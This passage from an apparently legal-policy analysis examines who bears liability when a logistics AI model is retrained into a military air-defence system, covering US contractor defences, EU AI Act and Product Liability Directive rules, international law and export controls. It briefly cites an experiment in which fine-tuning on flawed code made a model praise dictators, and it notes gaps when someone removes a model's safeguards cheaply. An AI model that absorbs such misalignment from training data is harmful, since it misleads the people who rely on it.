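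A vendor that concealed a known danger would lose Boyle's protection, however carefully the department had specified the model. Suppose the vendor's engineers had found that Waybill invented details when data were sparse, and nobody told the department. The vendor could still rely on Boyle if the department's own testers had found the problem, because a supplier need not warn the government of a danger the government already knows about. The vendor might also argue that it knew of a limitation but not a danger, since an invented detail in a fuel forecast usually does little harm.

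That excuse would weaken once the vendor learned about Lookout. If its warning to the department did not mention the problem with sparse data, the families' lawyers would ask why. It is unclear how Boyle's duty to warn applies to something a supplier learns after delivery, though some states impose their own duty to warn after delivery. The families would also have to show that a fuller warning would have changed the outcome, perhaps because the commander would have ordered a second check on alarms based on few radar returns.

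If the vendor's engineers helped to turn Waybill into Lookout, Hencely becomes a much closer precedent. The families could sue over the engineers' work as well as the product, and the court would need to know who made each decision. If an officer chose the alarm threshold after the engineers explained how many false alarms it would produce, a state-law claim about that choice would probably fail because the military made it. If the engineers chose the threshold without telling anyone, or reported a test they had never run, the claim would probably go ahead.

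Miller & Chevalier advise contractors to gather evidence that the government approved how they carry out military policies. For an AI vendor, this would mean a dated record of who chose the training data, the threshold and the tests, and what the engineers had told those people about the risks. The record would also help officials see which decisions they had left to the vendor.

United States law gives vendors a reason to refuse to help retrain a system they have sold. A vendor that takes no part in the retraining has a good chance of avoiding liability for its effects. One that sends engineers may share liability, even though their knowledge of the original training could prevent an accident.

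### Does a usage restriction count as a warning?

If Waybill's licence permitted only logistics planning, the vendor might claim after the accident that this restriction had warned the department not to use the model in air defence. The claim is weak if the licence gave no reason for the restriction. Boyle requires a warning about dangers, and the restriction might exist because the vendor had moral objections, charged more for other uses or had agreed to leave that market to another company. An official who read "logistics planning only" would not learn that the model invented details or had never processed a radar track.

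The same licence could serve as a real warning if it explained the risk. For example, it could state that the vendor had not tested Waybill on radar data, and that the model invented supply records in 3 per cent of tests with incomplete information. An official could then decide whether to run more tests, add a human check or accept the danger. If the department went ahead knowing this, the vendor could argue much more convincingly that the government had chosen to take the risk. The vendor would still have to satisfy Boyle's other conditions, because a warning does not make a stock model one built to government specifications.

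The warning also has to reach the government, and an integrator can leave it out of its own contract, just as it can leave out a usage policy. The vendor would be wise to send a technical notice directly to the department if its contracts and the classification rules allow it.

A restriction can also help the vendor as evidence that the department misused the product. But it can hurt the vendor too, because the families could argue that a company that forbade use in air defence must have foreseen that use. If the vendor discovered the breach and kept supplying updates without comment, it would have even more difficulty claiming that the use was unexpected.

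A vendor that accepts an any-lawful-use clause probably has more need to give a warning, because it can no longer argue that its contract ruled out the use that caused the harm.

### Indemnity and insurance

A vendor without a reliable defence can ask the government to indemnify it, meaning to cover its losses. Public Law 85-804 allows this for unusually hazardous or nuclear risks. Miller & Chevalier recommend raising indemnification with contracting officers where insurance is unavailable or insufficient.

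The law would be of limited use in the Waybill case. A contractor has to ask for the indemnity, and the government does not have to agree. Forecasting demand for fuel is not unusually hazardous, so the vendor would have had little reason to ask and a poor chance of success. Air defence is much more likely to qualify, but the parties had already signed their contracts by the time Waybill became Lookout. If a vendor sells through an integrator, the government's promise to the integrator might not cover the vendor. Even a vendor with an indemnity could be sued and would have to defend itself, and if it lost, taxpayers would pay the families.

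Insurance is the more ordinary solution. Miller & Chevalier suggest that contractors find out the cost of extending their cover to battlefield injuries and ask the government to pay it through the contract price. Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) reported, five days after Hencely, that defence contractors were likely to reconsider their pricing and approach to risk. An insurer would find Lookout difficult to price because nobody has long experience of accidents with such systems, and the customer can change the product without telling the vendor or the insurer.

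A company that has no indemnity in its contract may be unable to recover its losses from the government. CACI Premier Technology, a Virginia contractor facing a $42 million judgment, tried to make the United States cover it. Virginia Lawyers Weekly's *Government contractor liable for abuses at Abu Ghraib* (2026) quotes the Fourth Circuit's March 2026 ruling that sovereign immunity barred the claim. The court later withdrew that opinion. Its new decision, *Al Shimari v. CACI Premier Technology* (2026), threw out the judgment against CACI and dismissed the company's claim as moot. The March ruling is therefore no longer binding, but it still gives suppliers a reason to negotiate an indemnity before an accident rather than after one.

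### Claims by foreign civilians

The judgment against CACI came from a lawsuit that Iraqi civilians began in 2008. In 2003 the company had supplied interrogators to Abu Ghraib, a prison in Iraq that the US military controlled. The interrogators formally worked under military command. According to the Fourth Circuit's March opinion, later evidence showed a "command vacuum" in which the military did not supervise the interrogators adequately and the interrogators told military police how to treat detainees. Three former detainees argued that CACI's employees had conspired with the military police to abuse them before interrogations. In November 2024 a jury awarded each man $3 million in compensation and $11 million in punitive damages.

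The men relied on the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets foreigners sue in federal court over violations of the law of nations. They had also made state-law claims but dropped them during the case. The Fourth Circuit upheld the verdict in March 2026, but a Supreme Court decision about a technology company soon undermined it.

In Cisco Systems v. Doe, members of the Falun Gong religious movement accused Cisco of supplying surveillance technology that helped the Chinese government persecute them. On 23 June the Supreme Court held that courts cannot create new causes of action under the Alien Tort Statute. It also held that the Torture Victim Protection Act does not make people liable for aiding and abetting torture, according to Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Bars Creation of New Causes of Action* (2026). Foreign civilians who accused an AI vendor of helping a government abuse them would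 face the same obstacles.

The Supreme Court left room for claims that correspond to three offences known to eighteenth-century lawyers: violating a safe conduct (an official promise of safe passage), infringing the rights of ambassadors, and piracy. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fallout from Cisco in Human Rights Cases, Part I* (2026) explains that the Iraqis compared CACI to pirates because it had acted cruelly, for profit, without a government's authority and outside the jurisdiction of any foreign state. The Fourth Circuit rejected this argument and ordered the case dismissed on 28 August. In a separate opinion, Judge Marvin Quattlebaum objected that piracy means robbery at sea. On 30 November, the Center for Constitutional Rights, which represents the Iraqis, announced in *Iraqis Tortured at Abu Ghraib Ask Supreme Court to Restore Historic Verdict* (2026) that they had asked the Supreme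 Court to reinstate the verdict.

The Fourth Circuit dismissed the case because the Alien Tort Statute no longer supported the claims. It did not clear CACI of wrongdoing, and its decision does not determine whether a foreign civilian could sue a contractor for negligence under state law. Hencely may have made such suits easier, because one of the appeals court decisions it displaced, Saleh v. Titan Corp. (2009), had blocked state-law claims by Iraqis over abuse at the same prison. The plaintiffs in Cisco are also trying to continue under state law and argue that the federal court still has jurisdiction over those claims.

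If Lookout's mistake had brought down a foreign airliner, the passengers' families could try a negligence claim against the vendor, under either an American state's law or the law of the place where the aircraft crashed. They would still face defences that Hencely did not remove. Under the political question doctrine, courts decline to decide matters that the Constitution leaves to Congress or the president. The government can also invoke the state secrets privilege to keep sensitive evidence out of court. It would have good reason to withhold Lookout's logs, because they could show an enemy how the air-defence system works. Without the logs, the families might be unable to prove that Lookout had ranked the airliner as a threat.

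## How does European law treat a buyer who modifies or renames the system?

In the European Union, a company or public body that changes an AI product can take on the maker's legal duties under two laws. The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) imposes safety duties that apply before anyone is harmed, and a new Product Liability Directive determines who compensates injured people. The AI Act exempts military systems but the directive does not, so the directive matters more to a vendor whose model contributes to a death in a military operation.

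### The military exclusion

The AI Act does not apply to systems supplied or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". This exemption, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, covers systems "with or without modification" and every type of organisation. A private contractor that retrained Lookout for the ministry would therefore be as exempt as the ministry. *Recital 24*, a passage from the Act's preamble also reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, justifies the exemption on the grounds that the EU treaties leave national security to the member states and that public international law is the more suitable framework for military AI.

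If the ministry in the invented case belonged to an EU country, the Act would not apply to Lookout as long as it only warned of attacks. The ministry could then retrain and rename the system without taking on any duties under the Act.

The exemption depends on the use, so it can end without any change to the software. Under Recital 24, the Act applies if somebody uses a military system for civilian, humanitarian or police work, even temporarily, and that user must make sure it complies. Suppose the border police borrow Lookout, retrain it on travel records and use it to rank travellers by security risk. The police would be responsible for compliance, and the defence ministry's use would remain exempt. A vendor that sells one system for both military and civilian purposes has to comply because of the civilian sales, but this does not restrict how the armed forces use it.

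The AI Act exempts national security uses but not public security uses, and the two can be hard to distinguish. A counter-terrorism unit at an airport might plausibly claim to protect either. *The AI Act National Security Exception*, an article on the legal site Verfassungsblog, argues that the exclusion conflicts with earlier EU case law and that a future ruling might narrow it. In Privacy International (2020), for example, the EU's Court of Justice held that a government could not escape EU privacy rules for telecoms companies merely by citing national security.

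The exclusion also refers only to AI systems, not to the general-purpose models inside them. A vendor that sells a model commercially in the EU therefore keeps its duties for that model even if one of its customers is an army. It is less clear whether those duties apply to a model made only for national security customers, as Claude Gov was.

### How a user becomes the provider

The AI Act places most duties on the "provider", normally whoever develops a system and supplies it under their own name. The definition in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 3* includes public authorities, so a police force can be a provider. The heaviest duties concern "high-risk" systems, such as those for certain uses in policing, border control, employment and critical infrastructure. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, document how it works and assess whether it meets the Act's requirements before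 supplying it.

Under Article 25, somebody else becomes the provider of a high-risk system if they do any of the following:

- put their name or trademark on a system that is already high-risk
- substantially modify a high-risk system that remains high-risk
- change the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk

The border police would meet the last condition because Waybill was not high-risk when it planned fuel deliveries, but ranking travellers by security risk is a high-risk use. The police would become the provider even if they kept the name Waybill and never retrained the model. Renaming a system makes the buyer its provider only if the system is already high-risk, and a contract can then assign the provider's duties differently.

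Ordinary organisations can become providers in the same way. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) gives the example of an organisation that builds an AI agent to sift job applications. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, a system remains high-risk even if a person reviews its output, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*. It also remains high-risk if it is split into several smaller systems, because regulators would assess the combination. The police could not avoid the Act by having an officer approve each ranking.

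"Substantial modification" is harder to apply to a model. The Act defines it as a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its purpose. Retraining that the provider assessed in advance need not count. Even brief unplanned retraining might count, but somebody would have to test the model to see whether it still complied. The Commission was still preparing guidance on this point in June 2026, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026).

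### What the original provider still owes

When somebody else becomes the provider of a system, the original provider loses that status for the system but must still help the new one. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act to specify this help. Under the consolidated text in AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, the original provider must supply enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. It can still protect its trade secrets. The amendment also made breaches of these duties punishable by fines under the Act, which for most large companies can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

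These duties would give the police much of what the defence ministry lacked when it built Lookout. If the vendor knew that Waybill invented details when data were sparse, it would have to tell the police.

But the vendor can opt out of helping if it has "clearly specified" that nobody is to change its system into a high-risk one. Many vendors will probably do so, because the draft guidelines give them another reason to exclude high-risk uses. According to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, a provider that presents a system as broadly applicable, without consistently excluding such uses, will be taken to intend them. The vendor would then be the provider of a high-risk system from the start. An exclusion hidden in the terms of service is not enough if the vendor's advertising promotes the excluded use. That rule concerns how regulators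 classify a system, but a court might reason similarly about the opt-out.

If the vendor sold Waybill only to armed forces, the Act did not apply to that sale, so the vendor could argue that it was never a "provider" and owes the police nothing. The Act does not clearly settle this, so a police force that wants to reuse a military system should contract for the vendor's help before it starts.

Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of a model inside it to agree in writing on the information and access that the provider needs. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model. Developers of open-weight models may therefore face the difficulty that contractors raised about GSA's clause.

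### When these duties begin

Article 25 was due to apply to high-risk systems from August 2026. The amendment postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including policing and border control, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products, such as medical devices. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect.

Public bodies may have longer to comply. If the border police started using their version of Lookout in June 2027, the high-risk rules would apply once the police significantly changed its design after 2 December 2027. Without such a change, the police would have until 2 August 2030 to comply. It is uncertain whether retraining alone counts as a change of design. If it does not, the police could retrain the model several times before the rules applied.

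### The one-third test for modified models

Since August 2025, the Act has imposed separate duties on providers of general-purpose models. They must document how they trained the model and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic risk", meaning the risk of large-scale harm across the EU. If these duties applied to every company that retrained a model, they might cover thousands of small developers.

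Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a modifier normally becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Even then, the documentation duties cover only the changes and the new data. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, most fine-tuning falls below this threshold. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

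A worked example shows how far below it a military customer might be. Suppose Waybill's base model has 70 billion weights and the vendor trained it on 7 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. A common estimate of training computation is six operations for each weight and token:

6 × 70 billion × 7 trillion ≈ 2.9 × 10^24 operations

The threshold is a third of this, or about 9.8 × 10^23. The table compares it with two kinds of retraining, assuming each passes through the data once and adjusts all the weights. The last row is for 6,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each, the same number of examples as in the flawed-code experiment that made a model praise dictators.

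| Training | Tokens | Operations | Share of original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 7 trillion | 2.9 × 10^24 | 100% |
| Commission's threshold | 2.3 trillion | 9.8 × 10^23 | 33% |
| Retraining on radar records | 100 million | 4.2 × 10^19 | 0.0014% |
| Retraining on 6,000 examples | 6 million | 2.5 × 10^18 | 0.00009% |

The ministry would have to repeat the radar retraining more than 23,000 times to reach the threshold. Vendors often keep their training figures secret, so the guidelines set a fallback threshold for modifiers who don't know the original figure and can't estimate it. For a model like this one, below the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk, the fallback is a third of 10^23 operations. That equals retraining on about 79 billion tokens, nearly 800 times the radar data.

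Computation is a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed. It mainly reflects the size of the model and the amount of data, but the effect of retraining also depends on what the data contain. The Commission could reasonably reply that a company can calculate computation in advance, whereas under a test based on behaviour it would not know its duties until it had finished retraining. The guidelines also treat the figure as indicative, and the underlying question is whether the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk have changed significantly.

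The test matters less for the border police, because Article 25 has no computation threshold. They would be responsible for the whole high-risk system even if they had retrained the model for an hour on one computer. The rules leave a wider gap when somebody removes a powerful model's safeguards with little computation and uses the result for something not on the high-risk list.

### Compensation under the Product Liability Directive

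The new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers products that reach the EU market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software as a product, whether the customer installs it or uses it through a cloud service. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's reasonably foreseeable use and whether it can keep learning.

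Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for certain losses, mainly death, injury and damage to private property. If Lookout's mistake led a missile crew to shoot down an airliner, the passengers' families could claim. The airline could not claim for the aircraft, nor the ministry for the missile.

Under the directive, a manufacturer can also remain responsible after the sale if the product is still within its control. This is the case if the manufacturer can still supply updates, or if it authorises or consents to somebody else's modification. A vendor that runs its model as a service plainly keeps control, and could be liable for a dangerous update or for failing to supply one needed for safety. A vendor whose model runs on an isolated network would have a good defence if it had supplied a corrected version and the ministry had failed to install it.

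Vendors could be more exposed to liability if they consented to the change. If Waybill's licence allowed the ministry to retrain the model, the families might argue that the vendor had authorised the retraining, so it remained within the vendor's control. The vendor would reply that general permission to modify software is not consent to turn a fuel planner into an air-defence system. That reply is sensible, but courts have not yet decided the point, so a careful vendor would specify which kinds of retraining it permits.

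Under the directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and supplies it or puts it into use in the course of a commercial activity, can be treated as its manufacturer. An integrator that retrained Waybill for a fee would probably qualify, but a ministry that retrained it for its own forces probably would not, because national defence is unlikely to count as a commercial activity.

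A company that the families sued could rely on several defences:

- The defect probably did not exist when the product reached the market. This would help the vendor if the ministry's retraining created the fault, but not if the retraining was within the vendor's control.
- Nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. The standard is what science knew, not what the vendor had bothered to test.
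- Legal requirements caused the defect. A specification in a procurement contract is probably not a legal requirement, so this is much narrower than the American defence for suppliers that follow government-approved designs.
- The fault in a component came from the design of the larger product or its maker's instructions. A vendor could use this defence against blame for an integrator's choices.
- The fault lay in a part that the modifier did not affect. An integrator that had retrained the whole model would struggle to show this.

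The directive also helps claimants with evidence. A court can order a company to disclose evidence it holds, and can presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the defect or link is likely. A disclosure order against the vendor would be less useful in the Lookout case if only the ministry held the logs.

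### National law, immunity and combat

EU countries have to write the directive into their own law by 9 December 2026. A directive does not by itself create duties between private parties, so in a country that missed the deadline, the families would have to sue the vendor under existing national law. Judges must interpret that law in line with the directive as far as they can. The families might also sue the state for failing to act in time. National laws can differ, particularly on the scientific-knowledge defence. Finland and Luxembourg refused to allow it under the 1985 directive, and the new one lets countries keep such exceptions. Software delivered before the change remains under the old rules, which did not clearly cover software.

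Claims against the armed forces face other obstacles. In Lechouritou (2007), the Court of Justice held that Greek victims of a wartime massacre could not use Europe's rules on civil jurisdiction to sue Germany, because military operations are an exercise of state power. A foreign state can usually also claim immunity for such acts. National courts may also protect their own governments from liability. In 2016, Germany's Federal Court of Justice heard a case about a German officer who had ordered an air strike that killed many civilians near Kunduz in Afghanistan. It held that the country's law on official liability did not cover combat operations abroad.

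A private vendor does not normally share the state's immunity, so it might again be the only party the families can sue. Under the directive, as under some American state laws, the vendor could owe full compensation for a defect in Waybill even if the ministry was also at fault. It could try to recover part of the money from the ministry, but immunity or national combat rules might prevent this. A court might also refuse to examine the military decision, or be unable to see the classified evidence. Nobody can yet say how judges would apply the directive to a military operation.

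### What a defence ministry can use

Of these rules, the Product Liability Directive is the most likely to apply to a military deployment, and it would mostly affect the companies involved. The AI Act affects military AI only indirectly, through a vendor's duties for models it also sells commercially and the rules that apply when police or civilian agencies reuse a military system.

Article 25 is still a useful pattern for a defence contract. A ministry could require the vendor to disclose known failure modes and give access for testing after a change of use. In return, the ministry could accept responsibility for any retraining it does itself. The contract should leave out the vendor's opt-out, because the ministry most needs the information when it uses the system in an unplanned way. The contract could divide the cost of an accident between ministry and vendor, but it could not remove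 an injured person's rights under the directive.

The one-third test would be a bad pattern for a contract or a future law on military AI, because almost no retraining by an army would reach the threshold. A rule that required new tests after any change to the weights or the purpose would cover the changes made to Waybill, but it would also lead to some unnecessary testing.

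## Who answers under international law?

Suppose Lookout's mistake leads the ministry's missile crew to shoot down a foreign airliner. State immunity may stop the passengers' families from suing the ministry in their home courts, but their government can bring a claim against the ministry's state under international law. Individuals can also face punishment for war crimes, and business people have gone to prison for helping to commit them. The legal tests for states and individuals differ, so a state may owe compensation for an attack even if no court could convict anyone.

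### Why the state answers for a system it bought

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the main rules in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. The articles are not a treaty, but international courts treat many of them as binding custom. A state is responsible if conduct counts as its own and breaches one of its international obligations.

Under Article 4, the conduct of a state's organs counts as the state's own conduct, and the armed forces are an organ. The missile crew's shot is therefore an act of the state, regardless of who trained the model or how the ministry describes the shot. Under Article 7, this holds even if the crew disobeyed orders. The ministry could not transfer responsibility to the vendor by contract, because the victims' state never agreed to that contract.

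Suppose that the integrator's engineers, working as contractors, run Lookout and lower its alarm threshold. Under Article 8, private people's conduct counts as the state's if they act on its instructions or under its direction or control. The International Court of Justice reads "control" narrowly. In Nicaragua v. United States (1986), it held that funding and equipping a rebel group was not enough, and that the state had to have effective control of the specific operation. Engineers who changed the threshold on an officer's orders would easily meet this test. If they changed it on their own initiative, the change might not count as the state's conduct, but the crew's shot still would.

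It is harder to show that the state breached an obligation. In an armed conflict, forces must aim only at military targets and do everything feasible to verify that their targets are military. Lawyers disagree about whether an honest and reasonable mistake breaches these rules. The duty to verify probably gives the claimant its best argument, because a ministry that connected a retrained model to its air defences without measuring the false-alarm rate did not do everything feasible. If the crisis had not yet become an armed conflict, the claimant could rely instead on the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, which requires states to refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight.

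In July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board, after its crew mistook the airliner for a fighter. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded the aircraft as climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending. An American appeals court dismissed the families' lawsuits against both the United States and the companies that built Aegis. Iran took the United States to the International Court of Justice, and the two governments settled in 1996. The United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million without accepting legal liability. Many such disputes end in negotiation, partly because the international court can hear a case only if both states have consented to its jurisdiction.

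The vendor's home state could also be responsible. The government acts when it licenses the export or sells the system itself, although a private company's sale is not normally an act of its government. Article 16 makes a state responsible for aiding another state's wrongful act if it knows the circumstances and the act would also be wrongful if the assisting state committed it. The commission's commentary adds that the assisting state must have intended to help the wrongful act along, which is much harder to prove. Approving the export of a fuel planner would meet neither test. If the government kept approving updates after credible reports that the buyer was using the system to pick out civilians for attack, it would have the required knowledge, and the case could depend on whether the court also required intent, as the commentary does.

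### What a commander can be expected to know

Command responsibility makes military leaders criminally liable for failing to deal with their subordinates' crimes. The doctrine appears in Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC). Under Article 28, commanders are liable if they knew or should have known about crimes by forces under their effective control, and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent the crimes or have them investigated. Effective control means a practical ability to prevent or punish crimes, whatever the commander's formal rank. The United States, Russia and China have not joined the ICC, though American military law recognises a form of the doctrine.

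The doctrine does not fit software well, because Lookout is not a subordinate and cannot form a criminal intention. If the crew sincerely believed that the airliner was a bomber, there may be no crime for the commander to answer for. The doctrine would apply if the crew, knowing that Lookout often misidentified airliners as bombers, committed a war crime by firing recklessly or deliberately, and the commander had done nothing to stop them.

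A commander can also be guilty of giving an unlawful order. Most lawyers think the Rome Statute's general requirement of intent and knowledge excludes recklessness, which means consciously taking an unreasonable risk. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness for the crime of attacking civilians. A commander who relied on a badly tested warning system would therefore probably escape conviction at the ICC, but might be convicted by a court that followed the tribunal.

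A commander cannot inspect a retrained model for faults, but can ask whether anyone has tested it since the last retraining and what error rates they found. The staff's experience is also evidence. In the earlier example, they would notice that retraining had given them five times as many false alarms to check. If they also reported that several were airliners on scheduled routes, the commander could hardly claim afterwards that nobody could have known of the danger.

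Courts differ on how actively a commander must look for signs of crimes. The Yugoslav tribunal asked whether the commander already had information that gave notice of possible crimes, while the Rome Statute's "should have known" suggests a duty to make enquiries. Suppose that the vendor's warning about Waybill is in the procurement office's files, and nobody in air defence knows that Lookout is the same model. Those files would not count against the commander under the tribunal's approach, but under the Rome Statute's stricter one, a prosecutor could argue that a careful officer would have asked which model Lookout came from. It is fair to expect a commander to ask that question, but not to find a fault that the test engineers missed.

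### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues in "Killer Robots" (2007) that sufficiently autonomous weapons could kill people without anyone being responsible. Such a weapon would learn from experience and choose its targets for reasons its makers could not predict. Sparrow considers whether the programmers, the commander or the machine could be blamed if it committed what would otherwise be a war crime. The programmers may have disclosed the machine's limits, and they did not choose what it later learned. The commander sent it into battle but did not choose the target, and blaming the commander seems less fair the more autonomous the machine is. Nobody can meaningfully punish the machine, because it cannot suffer. Sparrow holds that a war can be fought justly only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it, so he concludes that using such weapons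 would be unethical.

One reply is that a commander can be blamed for choosing to send out an unpredictable weapon. Sparrow anticipated this. He accepts that officers answer for artillery shells that miss, but argues that a shell, unlike an autonomous weapon, does not choose where to land. His distinction matters less if the commander knew the weapon might choose badly, since people often answer for risks they knowingly impose on others.

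Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, in "Just War and Robots' Killings" (2016), argue that the important question is whether a weapon distributes risk fairly. They want public regulation of its design and manufacture. Officials could then be responsible for setting a tolerable failure rate, and engineers for meeting it, even if nobody was to blame for a particular failure within that rate. This seems right for ordinary engineering faults, but it works less well if the enemy is trying to cause failures, because the rate measured in tests may then be a poor guide to the rate in combat.

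In "War Torts" (2016), the lawyer Rebecca Crootof accepts that there is a gap in criminal law and argues that states should pay compensation for serious violations by autonomous weapons, even if no individual acted with criminal intent. This would help the victims, but it would not satisfy someone who thinks, as Sparrow does, that justice requires a culpable person.

Governments have had the same argument. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired UN talks on autonomous weapons, said in March 2026 that some states wanted new rules to bridge "supposed accountability gaps", according to The Straits Times' *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*. Existing law places duties on states and individuals, not on machines. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the draft working document of those talks, stated that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines".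 This principle does not establish which human is responsible.

Sparrow's argument applies less strongly to Lookout, because a commander gives the order and a crew fires. Holding someone responsible is still difficult in practice, because the vendor, the ministry's engineers and the commander each know only part of what happened, and each may have been slightly careless without committing a crime.

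### When helping becomes a crime

The ICC can try a company's officers but not the company itself. Under Article 25 of the Rome Statute, a person is liable for assisting a crime only if they did so "for the purpose of facilitating" it. A vendor's executive could argue that their purpose was to make money, even if the customer's crimes were widely known. Other courts have required only that the person knew the assistance would help someone commit a crime.

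Under the knowledge test, people who sell dual-use products risk conviction for their buyers' crimes. Frans van Anraat, a Dutch trader, sold Iraq large quantities of thiodiglycol, a textile-industry chemical that Saddam Hussein's government turned into mustard gas. Dutch courts convicted him of complicity in war crimes because he knew what Iraq wanted the chemical for and kept selling it. They acquitted him of complicity in genocide because the prosecution had not proved that he knew of any genocidal intent.

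The Yugoslav tribunal briefly gave general suppliers more protection. In 2013 it acquitted Momčilo Perišić, a former chief of the Yugoslav army, of aiding crimes by Bosnian Serb forces because he had not "specifically directed" his help towards the crimes. A vendor of a general-purpose model could have made a strong defence on that basis, since it supplies the model for everything from payroll to targeting. But another panel of the tribunal's appeal judges rejected the requirement a year later, so a vendor would be unwise to rely on it.

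A Swedish trial may soon show how far executives can be held criminally liable for business dealings with an army. Ian Lundin and Alex Schneiter held senior posts at Lundin Oil while it searched for oil in what is now South Sudan. Prosecutors accuse them of asking Sudan's government to make its military responsible for security at an exploration field, according to Africanews' *Swedish court to rule in December on oil execs accused in Sudan* (2026). The prosecutors say the army and an allied militia then bombed the area, shot civilians from helicopters and burned crops. Prosecutors want a 10-year sentence for Lundin and a six-year sentence for Schneiter. Both men deny the charges.

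The prosecution's case depends heavily on what the two men knew. Prosecutors say they understood, when the company made its security agreements, that the army would have to seize the area by force, according to mitk.am's *Շվեդ դատախազները պահանջում են բանտարկել նավթային ընկերությունների ղեկավարներին* (2026). TRT World's *Two oil executives go on trial in Sweden for 'war crimes'* reported that prosecutors also wanted to fine the company 3 million kronor and confiscate more than a billion that they said it had gained from the crimes. The trial ran from September 2023 to May 2026. The court had planned to give judgment on 3 December but needed more time to write it, and will now give it on 17 February 2027, according to Stockholms tingsrätt's *Judgment in the case concerning complicity in grave war crimes in Sudan* (2026).

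Even if the court convicts both men, the case will be an imperfect guide for AI vendors. The prosecutors say the executives asked for the army's protection, whereas a vendor may supply a model without asking for any operation. A closer parallel would be a vendor whose engineers adjusted Lookout to find a certain group of people after learning that the ministry was killing them.

The vendor's continuing support would be important evidence in such a case. A single sale of Waybill for planning fuel deliveries shows very little about what the vendor's officers knew, but updates and technical help after credible reports of crimes show much more, particularly if they made the criminal use easier. A vendor that runs the model as a service may have the customer's requests in its logs, so its officers would find it harder to claim they didn't know than if the model ran on an isolated network. Deliberately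 leaving the logs unread is a poor defence, because some courts treat people who avoid finding out the truth as if they knew it.

A vendor's warning to its customer can help either the prosecution or the defence. If the vendor tells the ministry that Lookout mistakes airliners for bombers, the warning shows that the vendor expected accidents, and an accident is not usually a war crime. If an executive writes that the ministry is deliberately attacking civilians, and the company then delivers the next update anyway, the letter proves that the executive knew about the attacks. It would also be some evidence that the executive did not want the crimes to happen, which matters under the Rome Statute's test of purpose. A clear warning can protect a supplier that keeps supplying from an American compensation claim, but in a criminal case about a customer's atrocities, the supplier would be much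 safer if it stopped.

### Export licences and end-use promises

A government can try to prevent misuse before a system leaves the country. The seller of a controlled item must apply for an export licence and say who will receive the item and what they will do with it. The buyer often has to sign an end-use undertaking, a promise to use the item only for the stated purpose and not to pass it to another country without permission. Officials may check after delivery that the buyer has kept its promise.

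In the United States, the State Department licenses commercial exports of weapons and of software made for them, and the Commerce Department licenses dual-use goods. A foreign government that buys American weapons generally needs US consent before it transfers them to a third state or changes their use. The State Department checks on commercial sales through its Blue Lantern programme, and the Pentagon checks on sales between governments through Golden Sentry.

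An ordinary commercial model sold for logistics would probably not count as a weapon, so the foreign ministry might never have made these promises. The legal position would change if the vendor's engineers helped to turn Waybill into Lookout. American rules treat help with a foreign military's weapons as a "defense service", which needs the State Department's approval even if the engineers bring no new software. Export rules could therefore cover the redeployment if the vendor took part in it, but might not if the ministry did the work alone.

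EU countries license arms exports themselves under common criteria. They must refuse a licence if there is a clear risk that the buyer will use the equipment in serious violations of humanitarian law, and they must consider whether it might end up elsewhere. The EU's Dual-Use Regulation covers physical goods and software sent electronically. It can also cover products that are not on its control list if they are for military use in a country under an arms embargo.

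### Controlling something the buyer can copy

These controls work best on things that officials can count. An inspector can compare the serial numbers on a buyer's missiles with those on the licence, and a missile sent to a third country would be missing from the store. Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so an inspector would find nothing missing. The 70 billion weights of the base model in the earlier example would take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, a common format, and fit on a portable drive.

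An inspector could search other computers for a file's digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from its contents, but would miss any retrained copy because changing even one weight changes the code. The inspector would also need access to those computers, which a state that had broken its promise would have little reason to grant. If the buyer were asked to delete the weights, nobody could prove that no copies remained.

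Banning updates to a military AI model would also put less pressure on a buyer that already held the model's weights than banning parts puts on a buyer of aircraft. In February 2024 a Dutch appeals court ordered the government to stop exporting F-35 parts to Israel because of the clear risk of serious violations of humanitarian law. In October 2025 the Dutch Supreme Court replaced that order with an instruction to the government to reassess the export licence.

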